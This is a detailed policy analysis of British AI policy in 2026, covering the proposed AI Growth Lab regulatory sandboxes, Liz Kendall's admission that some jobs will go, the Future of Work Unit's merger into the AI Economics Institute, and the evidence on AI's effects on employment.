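The Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO) is supposed to speed up British regulation. Kendall called it new, though the government had set it up inside DSIT 15 months earlier, in October 2024. It looks for rules that delay new products, brings together the departments and regulators responsible for those rules, and supports regulators' work on new technology, but it cannot change laws or overrule regulators.

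Kendall gave two examples of its work, a "drone blood delivery service" at Guy's and St Thomas' in London and street-sweeping robots in Milton Keynes. The drones carry blood samples for testing, not blood for transfusion. They fly from Guy's Hospital to a laboratory at St Thomas' in about two minutes, while a courier can take half an hour or more by road. Apian, a company founded by NHS doctors, runs the service with Wing, Alphabet's drone company.

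The obstacle was the rule that a drone's pilot must normally keep it in sight, which is impossible between two hospitals in central London. To fly a drone beyond the pilot's sight, an operator needs authorisation from the Civil Aviation Authority and must show that the flights will be safe for other aircraft and people below. The usual solution has been to keep other aircraft out of the drone's airspace, which is manageable for one trial route but not for dozens over a city.

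The Civil Aviation Authority authorised the flights under its existing powers. They began in autumn 2024, at about the time the RIO was set up. Kendall did not say what the office had done for the service, and given the dates, it probably did little to get the flights started. It may contribute more to the next stage, which is making such flights routine.

The obstacle for the robots is a much older law, the Highway Act 1835, which bans carriages from footways. But councils have a separate exemption for vehicles that clean footways, so the sweepers probably have a stronger legal basis than the delivery robots that have been running in Milton Keynes since 2018. Neither of Kendall's examples seems to have needed a change in the law, though the AI Growth Lab is meant for products that need one.

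### How a regulatory sandbox works

Most British sandboxes are advisory, meaning that a regulator helps a firm understand the rules but does not relax them. The government wants the power to create statutory sandboxes, in which it could suspend or adapt a law for the firms taking part. Its guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), sets out how one would work:

1. The government identifies a law that stops firms from offering a new kind of product.
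2. Ministers legislate to create a sandbox for that kind of product.
3. Firms apply to join. Those that succeed agree the scope of the test and the safeguards with the supervisor.
4. They test the product for a limited time, possibly with real customers, and the supervisor can pause or stop the test if risks emerge.
5. The government evaluates the evidence and decides whether to change the law permanently for everyone.

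A firm cannot bring its own legal problem to the sandbox and ask for an exemption until ministers have chosen that problem and legislated for it. A start-up with a year's money in the bank may not be able to wait that long.

### Which rules the Lab could relax

The fullest description of the Lab is in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the call for evidence that closed three weeks before Kendall's speech. DSIT proposed an Act of Parliament that would let ministers set up sandboxes through secondary legislation, which ministers draft and Parliament can approve or reject but almost never amend. Each sandbox would cover one subject, such as autonomous robots in factories, and list the rules it could modify. Each participating firm would need a licence with its own restrictions and monitoring.

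DSIT left open how long a pilot could last and who would run the Lab. Central government could run it, with sector regulators on an oversight committee, which would suit products used in many industries. Alternatively, a lead regulator could run each sandbox, which would suit heavily regulated fields such as medicine.

A firm in the Lab would still have to follow any rule that the sandbox had not modified, and its customers could still claim compensation under consumer law, contract or negligence. The Lab could end a pilot at any time. According to Raconteur, the licensing scheme was also designed to penalise firms that broke their agreements or created unacceptable risks.

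DSIT proposed "red lines" around laws that no sandbox could relax. It intended these to include consumer protections, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property.

One of DSIT's own examples shows how hard its red lines would be to apply. DSIT suggested that the Lab could test fully autonomous AI in radiology. Regulations on medical radiation require identifiable, registered professionals to take responsibility for each X-ray or scan, including its interpretation. AI can flag an abnormality or draft a report, but it cannot legally replace the professional who signs the report off. These regulations exist to protect patients, so they look very much like the safety provisions that DSIT wanted to put off limits. In its question to respondents about red lines, however, DSIT named human rights, consumer rights, workers' protection and intellectual property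 but not safety. The radiology trial could go ahead only if safety rules were not fully protected, which would mean the red line on safety was not absolute.

Devolution also limits the proposal. DSIT intended the Lab to cover matters reserved to Westminster and hoped to work with the devolved governments on the rest. Planning, another of DSIT's examples, is devolved, so a planning sandbox might apply only in England.

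### Responses, a Bill and an advisory Lab

DSIT promised to publish a summary of the responses, with a list of the organisations that had replied. In May 2026, an MP or peer asked whether it planned to publish a response. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the evidence would inform policy, but did not say whether DSIT would publish one. He confirmed that the government intended to legislate, as the then chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had announced in her Mais Lecture, an annual speech on the economy.

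The government included the plan in the King's Speech of May 2026, which sets out its legislative programme. Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that there was no dedicated AI Bill. The Regulating for Growth Bill would instead create sandbox powers for the whole economy, covering AI and fields such as medicines and autonomous ships. It would also give regulators a stronger duty to consider economic growth. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this duty is not supposed to undermine regulators' core objectives. It may eventually affect more AI companies than the sandboxes do, since it would influence regulators' ordinary decisions as well as a few pilots.

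In September Healey, by then chancellor, promised that the powers would be ready to use in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026). On 25 November Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still called the Bill "proposed". The Lab could not run a trial under relaxed rules in 2026 because the power to relax them did not exist.

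Meanwhile the government had launched a more modest scheme under the same name. Its announcement of 8 June, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, describes how four regulators help law firms, conveyancers and technology companies work out how the current rules apply to their products. Legal requirements stay the same, and taking part does not count as approval. New Law Journal gives the example of a conveyancing firm that has developed an AI tool to highlight problems in a property purchase. The firm could use the Lab to test the tool and find ways to explain to potential users why it flags particular issues. Applications opened on 3 August, according to *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026).

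This may be useful to firms that have to deal with several regulators at once. But in its call for evidence, DSIT had argued for the Lab by contrasting it with advisory sandboxes, which it said most British sandboxes already were. The sandbox the government opened in 2026 was also advisory.

### Results from existing sandboxes

Britain already has several sandboxes, with very different powers.

| Sandbox | Who runs it | What it can relax |
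|---|---|---|
| FCA regulatory sandbox, since 2016 | FCA | Some of the FCA's own rules, but not Acts of Parliament |
| AI Airlock, since 2024 | MHRA | Nothing |
| Digital Securities Sandbox, since 2024 | Bank of England and FCA | Specified laws on trading and settling securities |
| Advisory AI Growth Lab, since June 2026 | Four legal and data regulators | Nothing |
| Statutory AI Growth Lab, proposed | Undecided | Laws that ministers specify, outside the red lines |

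The AI Airlock deals with AI that may count as a medical device. According to DSIT, the scheme's second phase includes TORTUS, a tool that listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and writes up the notes. Software that only takes dictation may need little regulation, but a tool that influences treatment needs evidence that it is safe and effective. The developer also wants to keep improving its model, while medical device rules are generally written for products that stay as they were when the regulator assessed them. The MHRA and the company are working out how often the model can change without new paperwork. So far, the main benefit is a better understanding of how to regulate such products.

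The FCA has the longest record, and DSIT relied on it heavily. DSIT said the FCA's innovation programme had cut the time firms took to reach the market by 40 per cent compared with standard authorisation. It also expected companies in the Growth Lab to receive 6.6 times as much investment as they would without a sandbox. Both figures come from a 2023 OECD report.

Neither is a good forecast for the Lab. The FCA accepts only some of the firms that apply, and a company good enough to be chosen would probably attract more investment anyway. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, including Giulio Cornelli and Sebastian Doerr, allowed for this by comparing firms that had entered the FCA's sandbox with others that entered later. They found that entry raised the capital a firm obtained by about 15 per cent over two years, a worthwhile gain but far smaller than 6.6 times.

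DSIT also cited the FCA's results as evidence for sandboxes that change statutes, although the FCA cannot set aside an Act of Parliament. Firms in the FCA's sandbox benefit from close contact with the regulator and sometimes from waivers of the FCA's own rules. If that is enough to bring products to market faster, the results support advisory schemes at least as much as the new powers. The Digital Securities Sandbox is a closer precedent because it modifies legislation, but it runs until January 2029 and covers a specialised area of finance.

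### The case for faster change

Supporters of the Lab argue that ordinary reform is too slow for AI. A pilot can show ministers how a product performs before they change the law for everyone, which is better than relying on the developer's predictions. DSIT estimated that removing unnecessary legal barriers in areas such as legal services and planning could be worth billions of pounds by 2035, though the estimate comes from internal analysis.

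Small firms may have the most to gain. In *Taming Leviathan*, a report from King's College London, the former Treasury official John Kingman and the former Labour minister Shriti Vadera cite survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about eighteen times as long per employee on complying with regulation as medium-sized ones (Kingman and Vadera, 2026). ACT (2026), a trade association for software developers, told DSIT that a single framework would spare small companies from dealing with several regulators, but warned that the Lab could become a process that only larger and more experienced firms knew how to use.

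The size of the problem is less certain. DSIT said that 60 per cent of businesses responding to an earlier call for evidence saw regulation as a barrier to adopting AI, but businesses with a complaint are more likely to respond. In the ONS's much broader survey, firms cited a lack of expertise more often than regulation.

Chris Carr, who spent three years developing proposals for a broader Regulators Bill, doubted in Long Finance's *The Regulating For Growth Bill* that ministers could make sandbox changes permanent quickly, and expected more complexity. If a pilot ends before the law changes, the firm has to withdraw a product that works. DSIT had called this danger a "regulatory cliff-edge" and proposed to avoid it by letting ministers make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation.

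### Patients, workers and Parliament

Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, made the main case against relaxing the law. It wanted the government to help firms understand existing regulations instead of suspending safeguards, and to let the people most affected by AI systems take part in decisions. It asked for the red lines to also protect equality law, data protection principles and environmental standards. It said safety standards must stay in place where a mistake could cause irreversible harm.

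DSIT's promise that people could still claim compensation does little to meet the last demand. Compensation cannot reverse the harm from a missed cancer, and a claim may be difficult to bring. If a sandbox removes the professional who signs off a scan, the patient can still sue the hospital, but it is unclear whether Britain's 1987 product liability law covers standalone software. Supervision and the power to stop a pilot reduce the number of patients at risk, but do not help the first ones harmed.

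Responsible AI UK also warned of "risk washing", the danger that a place in an official sandbox makes a product look safer than it is. The government says that joining the advisory Lab is not an endorsement, which partly addresses this concern, but a start-up will still want to mention the Lab to investors. Richard Orpin, chief executive of the Legal Services Board, backed the advisory Lab but said that consumers' trust depends on strong safeguards. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that AI will not spread through the economy if people do not trust it.

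DSIT's promise to protect workers' rights helps only as far as existing law does, and that law contains little about AI that allocates shifts or scores performance. DSIT's proposal concentrated on removing barriers. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research charity, has a different use for sandboxes. Its *AI Growth Lab Consultation* (2025) describes an IFOW project to try out future regulation in workplaces before it becomes formal rules. A pilot of that kind could show that workers need a new protection as easily as it could show that a rule is unnecessary.

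The constitutional objection is that ministers could suspend laws passed by Parliament, and later change them permanently, without a new Act. A House of Lords committee complained about the growing use of such powers in 2021. MPs can vote against secondary legislation, but the Commons has not rejected any since 1979. DSIT answered that Parliament would have "appropriate" scrutiny, and asked respondents whether they also wanted a statutory oversight committee and public reporting.

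Healey's September announcement gave critics more reason to worry because, on the day he promised the sandbox powers, ministers also learned that they did not always have to hold public consultations. Secondary legislation with a short debate and no consultation would leave patients and workers few chances to object before a pilot began. Much therefore depends on whether the Act itself sets the red lines. If it does, ministers will normally need another Act to move them, but if it leaves them to secondary legislation, the ministers who want a pilot will also decide what is off limits.

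## The admission that some jobs will go, and the Future of Work Unit

After discussing regulatory sandboxes in the Bloomberg speech, Kendall turned to employment and said she wanted to be frank: "Some jobs will go. Others will be created in their place."

She did not estimate how many jobs would go, which ones or how soon, or say whether the new jobs would match the old ones in number, pay or location. The closest she came to a forecast was that AI "will create more good jobs", which could mean some extra good jobs or more jobs than it destroys. She made no prediction about particular occupations, but said people were worried about entry-level graduate jobs in finance, business and law, about hospitality and retail, and about a much wider range of work, including in the public sector, as AI and robotics come together. She was more definite about a job that AI had improved, describing a primary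 school teacher in her constituency who used it to plan lessons and saved the equivalent of 30 days a year.

Kendall set four aims, without giving a number or date for any of them. She wanted AI to increase both employment and growth, workers to get help adapting, and communities to be spared "the mistakes of past industrial change". She also wanted a future of fairness and dignity, in which the government helps people find better work.

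The third aim presumably refers to the 1980s, when pits and steelworks closed and towns lost their main employer. Job losses from AI may not follow that pattern. In July the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that the jobs most exposed in theory are white-collar and well paid, and that women hold many of them (the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). He added that earlier technological revolutions had tended to favour these workers, and also cities. A policy modelled on rescuing coalfield towns would not help an accounts assistant in Leeds whose firm stops replacing people who leave.

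By June, Kendall was putting the point more gently. She told the AI Adoption Summit that "some jobs are at risk". She also said that a clear majority of the public expected AI to cut more jobs than it created or enhanced, and that only one in ten young people thought society would share the benefits fairly.

### A unit inside DSIT

Kendall said the AI and the Future of Work Unit would provide the best analysis of AI's effect on the labour market and bring together four other departments (Work and Pensions, Education, Business and the Treasury) behind "a plan of practical help and support".

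The official description was more cautious. According to Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, a report for Civil Service World, the unit would research and monitor AI's effects to give timely advice on when the government should introduce new policies. This advice would be useful, but it isn't a plan to help workers. The unit would also lead a cross-government programme, whose principles appear in Bectu's *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and Future of Work panel*. They include treating work as fundamental to human dignity and putting economic growth through AI adoption first. The same officials therefore had to encourage firms to adopt AI and also look after the workers it might harm.

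Basing the unit in DSIT had a similar drawback. DSIT understood the technology but ran no job centres, colleges or benefits. It could ask larger departments to help displaced workers but could not make them pay for it.

Five outside experts advised the unit:

- Daniel Susskind, an economist and professor at Gresham College, whose 2020 book *A World Without Work* argues that machines may eventually leave too little work for people to do;
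- Diane Coyle, the Cambridge economist whose research on management and AI adoption came up earlier;
- Abigail Gilbert, co-director of the research charity IFOW;
- Naomi Weir of the CBI;
- Mike Clancy, general secretary of the trade union Prospect, who represented the TUC.

Coyle's worry is different from Susskind's. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), she criticises economists who study AI only as a way to raise productivity and rarely ask what the extra productivity is for. One of her examples is a set of scenarios from Anthropic, the most extreme of which combines annual economic growth of 15.4 per cent with unemployment of 12 per cent overall and 18 per cent among "cognitive" workers.

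Clancy's union mostly represents engineers, scientists and other specialists. Call-centre staff, shop workers and drivers, who may have fewer alternatives if their jobs go, belong to other unions and had no direct representative on the panel.

### The Pissarides Review

The idea for the unit came from outside government. Sir Christopher Pissarides, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on unemployment, led a three-year review of work and wellbeing, which IFOW hosted and the Nuffield Foundation funded with £1.8 million. In their final report, Pissarides, Skordis and colleagues (2025) recommended a Future of Work Unit and a minister to go with it. Gilbert, whom the government appointed to advise the unit, was the review's programme director and one of the report's authors.

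IFOW welcomed the unit in its *DSIT Announcement* (2026) as a key recommendation of the review. But Kendall put it in her own department, whereas Pissarides and his colleagues had wanted it at the centre of government. They argued that automation affects skills, health, regional inequality and pay at once, and that no single department deals with all of these. The government moved closer to the original design in July, when Andy Burnham appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet and created a Minister for the Future of Work, as IFOW's *Building government capacity for the future of work* (2026) records.

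### What the government knew in January

On the day of the speech, the UK government published the labour market assessment that earlier sections cite for adoption figures. Officials admitted at the start of the assessment that the evidence did not yet clearly answer many of the questions that matter most for policy. Kendall therefore had a good reason not to estimate job losses, although she did not mention it.

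Officials were most confident about what AI could do. The length of coding, cybersecurity and research tasks that AI agents could complete alone was doubling about every seven months. One evaluation used more than 1,300 tasks from the work of experienced professionals, who spent an average of seven hours on each. The best model matched or beat the experts in nearly half of cases. The tasks came with precise instructions, which real work often lacks, but the test also predates the much stronger models of 2026.

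Evidence on productivity was patchier. Experiments had found that AI sped up work by amounts ranging from 20 per cent for some kinds of IT support to 59 per cent for writing. Officials warned that offices are messier than experiments and that firms may slow down at first while they learn to use the tools.

### Exposure and complementarity

The most quoted figure in the assessment, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is that around 70 per cent of British workers are in occupations with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, compared with about 60 per cent in the United States. This is not a forecast that 70 per cent of jobs are in danger, though it is easy to misread as one.

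The IMF started from an index that the American researchers Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. They scored how closely each of several things AI can do, such as recognising images or modelling language, matches human abilities like memory or manual dexterity. An occupation gets a high score if it depends most on the abilities that AI matches best. The IMF counts an occupation as exposed if it scores above the middle of the ranking, so the 70 per cent figure depends partly on that cutoff.

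Exposure alone cannot show whether AI will help a worker or replace one. Judges and telephone salespeople both work with language, for example, but few people would accept a verdict from a machine. The IMF therefore added a second measure, complementarity, based on a job's social and physical setting, including how serious a mistake would be and how responsible the worker is for other people. In jobs with high complementarity, AI is more likely to raise workers' productivity than to replace them.

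| | Exposed, high complementarity | Exposed, low complementarity | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Average of advanced economies | 26% | 32% | 42% |

These figures are more reassuring than officials suggested when they used them to say that Britain had both more to gain and more to manage. Britain's share of workers in the vulnerable middle column equals the average for advanced economies and is only two points above the American share. All of Britain's extra exposure, compared with the average, is in jobs that AI is more likely to help. On this measure, Britain is no more at risk of displacement than other rich countries are on average, though nearly a third of workers is still a large group.

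The measure may be a poor guide to what will happen to jobs. Officials noted that researchers had not extensively tested such indices against later changes in jobs. In a similar exercise in 2013, Carl-Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation over perhaps a decade or two, but American employment was higher a decade later. Complementarity also depends on what society will tolerate, which can change. If patients come to trust an AI diagnosis, a doctor's job becomes more vulnerable even if the technology stays the same.

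### Job adverts and payrolls

Officials also reviewed studies of what had happened to jobs since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The most relevant to Britain is by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, who compared job adverts in occupations more and less exposed to AI. For each standard deviation of extra exposure (roughly the gap between a middling occupation and one in the top sixth), employers posted 3.9 per cent fewer adverts. The difference became statistically significant about seven months after the release and then grew, but adverts were back at their original level after around 20 months. Adverts fell mainly in well-paid occupations, with no significant change in low-paid ones.

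The consultancy McKinsey found a larger gap. Between 2022 and 2025, British job adverts fell by 38 per cent in highly exposed occupations and by 21 per cent in less exposed ones. The fall in less exposed occupations suggests that more than half of the decline in the highly exposed group had causes other than AI. McKinsey's figures also fit poorly with a full recovery after 20 months, so it is unclear whether the decline in exposed occupations was temporary or lasting.

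In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford University used payroll records, which count actual jobs. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by 13 per cent relative to others, after allowing for changes at their employers. Employment in less exposed roles held steady or grew. British officials reported the 13 per cent as a simple fall, but the relative finding is stronger in one respect, because a bad year at a particular company cannot explain why its young programmers did worse than its other young staff.

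Two other studies found almost no effect of AI on jobs. The Budget Lab at Yale University examined 33 months of American data and found that the mix of occupations was changing no faster than in earlier technological transitions, and that the share of workers in jobs exposed to AI was stable. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined records of individual workers with information on who used AI chatbots. Adoption had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even for people who used the tools intensively every day. Workplaces that adopted AI did not create or destroy jobs at a different rate from other workplaces.

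These results conflict less than they seem to. Yale's researchers looked at the whole workforce, in which young people in highly exposed jobs are a small minority. If they made up one worker in fifty, a 13 per cent fall in their number would reduce total employment by about a quarter of one per cent, which would be very hard to see in national statistics. The Danish findings on pay and hours cover people who already had jobs, so they would not include graduates whom nobody hired. The Danish evidence on workplaces is harder to reconcile with the American payroll data. Denmark may differ from the United States, or the effect may have appeared after the period the data cover.

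### Why exposure does not prove cause

Officials gave two reasons for caution about the studies that did find a decline. The first is that an occupation counts as exposed if AI could do some of its tasks, whether or not any employer has adopted it. If law firms that have never used AI advertise fewer paralegal jobs, something else is responsible for the fall.

The other reason is timing. Central banks began raising interest rates in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates hit information, finance and professional services especially hard, and these industries are also among the most exposed to AI. The pattern in Klein Teeselink's adverts fits this explanation quite well. If the months are counted from ChatGPT's release, the gap emerged in mid-2023 and closed in mid-2024. The Bank of England held its main rate at a peak of 5.25 per cent from August 2023 until August 2024.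 This does not prove that interest rates caused the dip, but if AI had caused it, the effect should have grown as the tools improved and more firms used them.

The number of 16- to 24-year-olds in computer programming in Britain fell by 44 per cent in 2024 alone, but AI may not be the cause, even though programming is one of the jobs it does best. Hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53 per cent of British job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, a period that included a rise in employers' National Insurance. Even without AI, an employer facing higher wage costs will cut junior posts first.

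Exposure measures can also miss work lost because of AI when no employer has replaced anyone with it. Frey, whose 2013 estimate was so high, gave MPs several examples in July (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence* (2026)). If AI makes accounting easier, British firms may move accounting jobs from London to Manila. If a householder uses a chatbot to fix a boiler, a heating engineer loses a call, though no index would rate heating engineers as highly exposed. New companies that use AI from the start may need few staff and drive older rivals out of business.

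Researchers could estimate AI's effect on jobs much more reliably by comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, and following their staff before and after. That requires linking records of who uses AI to records of who works where. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) holds payroll data on nearly every employee in Britain, but it does not routinely record their occupations.

### British evidence in 2026

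The British labour market was weak in 2026, especially for young people. Sasjkia Otto, a researcher at the left-leaning Fabian Society think tank, wrote in *The government must act now to ensure the AI transition benefits everybody* that unemployment had risen by nearly half a million since the end of 2022. Vacancies had dropped by more than a third and the redundancy rate had nearly doubled. On average, 70 graduates were competing for each entry-level role.

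The last figure may partly reflect AI in a different way. In a Lords debate in February, the Conservative peer Viscount Camrose complained that applicants were using AI to send out huge numbers of applications, which employers then used AI to sift (in Hansard's *AI* (2026)). When applying takes seconds, each vacancy attracts more people even if the numbers of graduates and jobs stay the same. Young people would still find it harder to get hired, but training them in AI would not help.

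In an executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which Bank of England economists worked on, a large majority of firms in four countries reported no change in employment from AI over the past three years. On average, firms expected AI to cut their workforces by 0.7 per cent over the next three. If that average applied to Britain's roughly 30 million employees, about 210,000 jobs would go. That would be a sizeable loss, but the economy normally sheds and creates far more jobs than that every year.

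Narayan told the committee that there were no signs of net job loss in Britain and no systematic pattern by age, gender or geography. Frey agreed that the impact was small, except in translation and coding. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who leads the TUC's work on AI policy, said that about 500 call-centre workers at British Gas were about to lose their jobs, partly because customers were using AI chatbots. Those who stayed got the angriest callers and the hardest problems, and he said the company refused to discuss paying them more for it.

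In November Catherine Fookes, a Labour MP, asked about the effect on entry-level jobs. Western replied that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today", but that the government was monitoring trends it expected in future. The statement is defensible, but it uses a narrow test. A firm that stops recruiting trainees because its senior staff can now do the work with AI has not replaced any of its workers, yet the evidence of an effect is strongest for this kind of cut in recruitment.

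That evidence had also grown since January, at least in America. In *What's Plan B?*, the policy writer Sam Freedman (2026) reports the Stanford team's updated finding that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that in less exposed ones. Freedman sees a broad consensus that the overall effect is still limited but that entry-level jobs in fields like accountancy, law and software are falling. That conclusion still relies heavily on American data when applied to Britain.

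### From unit to institute

The unit lasted just over four months under its own name. On 8 June the government folded it into the AI Economics Institute (AIEI), a joint organisation of DSIT and the Treasury, where its work became a "dedicated workstream". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes the Institute as the first government-backed body of its kind in the world. The Institute covers productivity and growth as well as jobs. It copies the structure of the AI Security Institute, with civil servants working alongside researchers hired from outside.

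Its chair is Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and former chief economist of the IMF, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics. In *Power and Progress*, written with Daron Acemoglu, he argues that new technology makes most people richer only when workers and governments have enough power to insist on it. He is more willing than British ministers to say which jobs are in danger. In a July interview (Wong, 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*), he said the likely default was that AI would replace many people who do relatively routine tasks, including white-collar workers at the start of their careers and people in compliance or information processing.

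The Institute's task is to fill the gaps that officials listed in January. According to its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), it plans to measure how deeply firms use AI, not just exposure to it. It will also build scenarios to test how different rates of AI progress and adoption would affect jobs, wages and the public finances. One of its research questions, which hardly featured in Kendall's speech, is how AI divides income between workers and the owners of capital.

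Data will decide whether any of this works. The Institute has three private sources, of unequal value:

- More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have agreed to share information on how they use AI and support their staff.
- LinkedIn provides data on skills and hiring, under an agreement the unit had already made.
- Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed a joint statement promising "close collaboration".

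The statement with the AI companies is the weakest of the three. The companies promised to share "insights" and build on data they already publish, but did not commit to handing over any particular records. They also have an interest in how the results look, since evidence of mass redundancies would invite regulation or taxes. The large employers volunteered, and employers with something to be proud of are the most likely to volunteer. LinkedIn covers office workers far better than drivers or cleaners. HMRC's records have none of these problems, but in June the government promised only to "explore" what HMRC and the Office for National Statistics could make available.

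The public may see less of the unit's results than the government first suggested. In January officials said the unit intended to publish updates on six groups of indicators, including job creation and outcomes for early-career workers, if departments agreed. In the June prospectus the government planned dashboards for use across government and said it would publish "selected analysis", so independent economists may not be able to check the dashboards themselves.

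The unit's output has been modest so far. Narayan told MPs that its first significant publication had come out at London Tech Week in June and used private data to track AI's effect on jobs in near real time. He relied on it when he said there had been no net job losses. In July the Labour MP Justin Madders complained that little had emerged about the unit since a press release in January, and asked how many people worked there. Narayan did not have the number but offered to send it in writing, and said recruitment was under way.

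DSIT, one of the Institute's two parent departments, was then abolished in July, six weeks after the Institute's launch. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers used an urgent question to press the new government on AI funding and strategy. The Institute survived, with the Cabinet Office replacing DSIT, and the chancellor gave it £23 million in the October Budget. Andrew Western, the employment minister, called this "an additional £23 million" in a reply of 30 November (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026). None of his replies that month quoted a finding from the Institute.

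These changes did the most damage to Kendall's plan of practical help. The Institute "is not a policy-setting body", and individual departments are responsible for responding to its findings. That makes sense for a research organisation, whose findings are more believable if it isn't defending a policy. But the Future of Work Unit was also supposed to coordinate the response, and the government did not clearly give that job to anyone else when the Unit became part of the Institute. The AI Taskforce and the Minister for the Future of Work are the obvious candidates.

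### Whether monitoring is enough

Almost everyone who gave a view supported the research, but people disagreed about whether the government could wait for the results before doing anything else.

The TUC's answer was a "no-regrets framework" of measures worth taking however AI turns out. Cantwell-Corn called the unit "a positive thing, absolutely", but pointed out that people are bad at predicting technology and that some of Britain's weaknesses are already known. He said private employers in Britain invest less in training than those in any other OECD country. Collective agreements cover 13 per cent of private-sector workers, against 88 per cent in Sweden, where a trade unionist had told him, "We don’t fear new technology. We fear old technology". Unions have an obvious interest in more collective bargaining, but better training would help workers whether the threat came from AI, foreign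 competition or a recession.

Clancy wanted a coordinated workforce plan. When he joined the panel, he warned that firms that cut junior posts now may run short of experienced people later. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because it would bear the expense of training juniors who may then leave for a competitor. That gives the government a case for intervening even if AI never reduces the total number of jobs.

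The best-known business figure at the July hearing was Baroness Lane-Fox, who had just stepped down as president of the British Chambers of Commerce. She thought policymakers were spending too long trying to predict which occupations AI would hit. She said she had "literally no idea" which jobs AI would change most, and she wanted access and training for everyone instead. Her argument is persuasive when forecasts are this poor. She also declared that she sits on the board of Multiverse, a training company that partners with the government on AI skills.

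Anna Thomas, the other co-director of IFOW, wanted the government to focus on helping people move between jobs. When Madders asked at the same hearing whether Britain was ready for driverless taxis, she said it was not. Taxi drivers have little financial cushion, few skills that transfer to other work and no clear path into it. Administrative staff in finance are also very exposed, but have better routes to other jobs. Cantwell-Corn said London had around 100,000 private hire drivers and that he knew of no substantial plan for them. He added that in American cities with driverless cars, the remaining drivers' earnings had fallen by about 10 per cent, so drivers can lose income well before they lose their jobs.

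Ministers are encouraging trials of driverless taxis, so they do not need a new institute to tell them that these will take work from taxi drivers. More monitoring data would help them judge how fast this will happen, but they could already decide what to offer the drivers.

In July more than 200 researchers, including 15 Nobel laureates and staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also called on governments and technology leaders to create policies and institutions to deal with AI's economic effects, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). Britain could cite its new Future of Work Unit as one such institution. Otto called for urgent reform of tax, social security and skills, which would cost far more than £23 million.

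In the February debate, Lord Leong said for the government that the unit was monitoring the labour market "in real time" and that ministers were planning for all possible outcomes. Four weeks earlier, officials had written that they were still developing the indicators for this monitoring. Lord Pitkeathley, a Labour peer, doubted that the government had tested what would happen if AI destroyed jobs much faster than it created them, and suggested that it should. Leong did not commit to a test, but pointed to the training target and the evidence that the unit would provide. In the summer, the Government Office for Science published scenarios for 2030, an exercise similar to the test Pitkeathley had suggested. Freedman highlights a scenario in which entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors and "only half of those replaced find new employment". He reckons this could push youth unemployment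 to between 30 and 40 per cent.

The scenario is not a forecast, and the figure is Freedman's own. He mainly complains that the government has no alternative plan if jobs become scarce. He notes that Alan Milburn, the former health secretary, assumed in his recent report on youth unemployment that there would be plenty of jobs for young people. Waiting for firm evidence is reasonable if change is slow and the government can respond quickly, but it is riskier here because new benefits and training systems take years to build, and the statistics may not establish the cause until much of the damage has happened.

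### The committee's inquiry

The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* was the main parliamentary inquiry into these questions. It took written evidence until 3 April and held three public hearings between April and July, with witnesses from banks, manufacturers, unions, councils and technology companies. Its chair, Liam Byrne, told ministers he had not heard any member of the cabinet explain boldly how AI could raise workers' pay, and that most workers were "pretty frightened". Kate Dearden, then the employment rights minister, replied that the government was "absolutely creating" that story. She called the evidence on job losses quite inconclusive.

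The inquiry had produced no report by early November. By then the committee, which changed its name along with the department it oversees, had opened a broader investigation, described in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report of 18 November drew on evidence from the workforce hearings but dealt with AI safety. The committee promised more reports on adoption, safety and governance, so a later one may cover jobs. In 2026, though, MPs questioned ministers about displacement but made no formal recommendations about it.

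### Help for people who lose their jobs

In late August the Labour MP Afzal Khan asked what the government was doing to reduce the risk of job displacement. In his answer of 8 September, Western listed the AI Economics Institute, free courses through AI Skills Boost, TechFirst training for more than 400,000 young people, new apprenticeships, and AI placements under the Jobs Guarantee, which offers paid work to long-term unemployed young people. He gave much the same list twice in November, adding apprenticeships at data centres.

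Most of these measures prepare people for jobs that use AI, and they are aimed largely at the young. A 50-year-old call-centre worker replaced by a chatbot can take a free online course, but it provides no income and doesn't guarantee work. None of Western's three answers included money or a job offer specifically for displaced workers, who have to rely on the same system as anyone else who is out of work.

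That system has gaps where AI may do most harm. Statutory redundancy pay goes only to employees with at least two years' service, so it excludes most graduates in their first job and those who were never hired. Self-employed drivers do not qualify either. Jobseeker's Allowance for people who have paid enough National Insurance lasts six months and pays less than £100 a week. Universal Credit lasts longer but depends on household income and savings, so a redundant accountant with a working spouse may get nothing.

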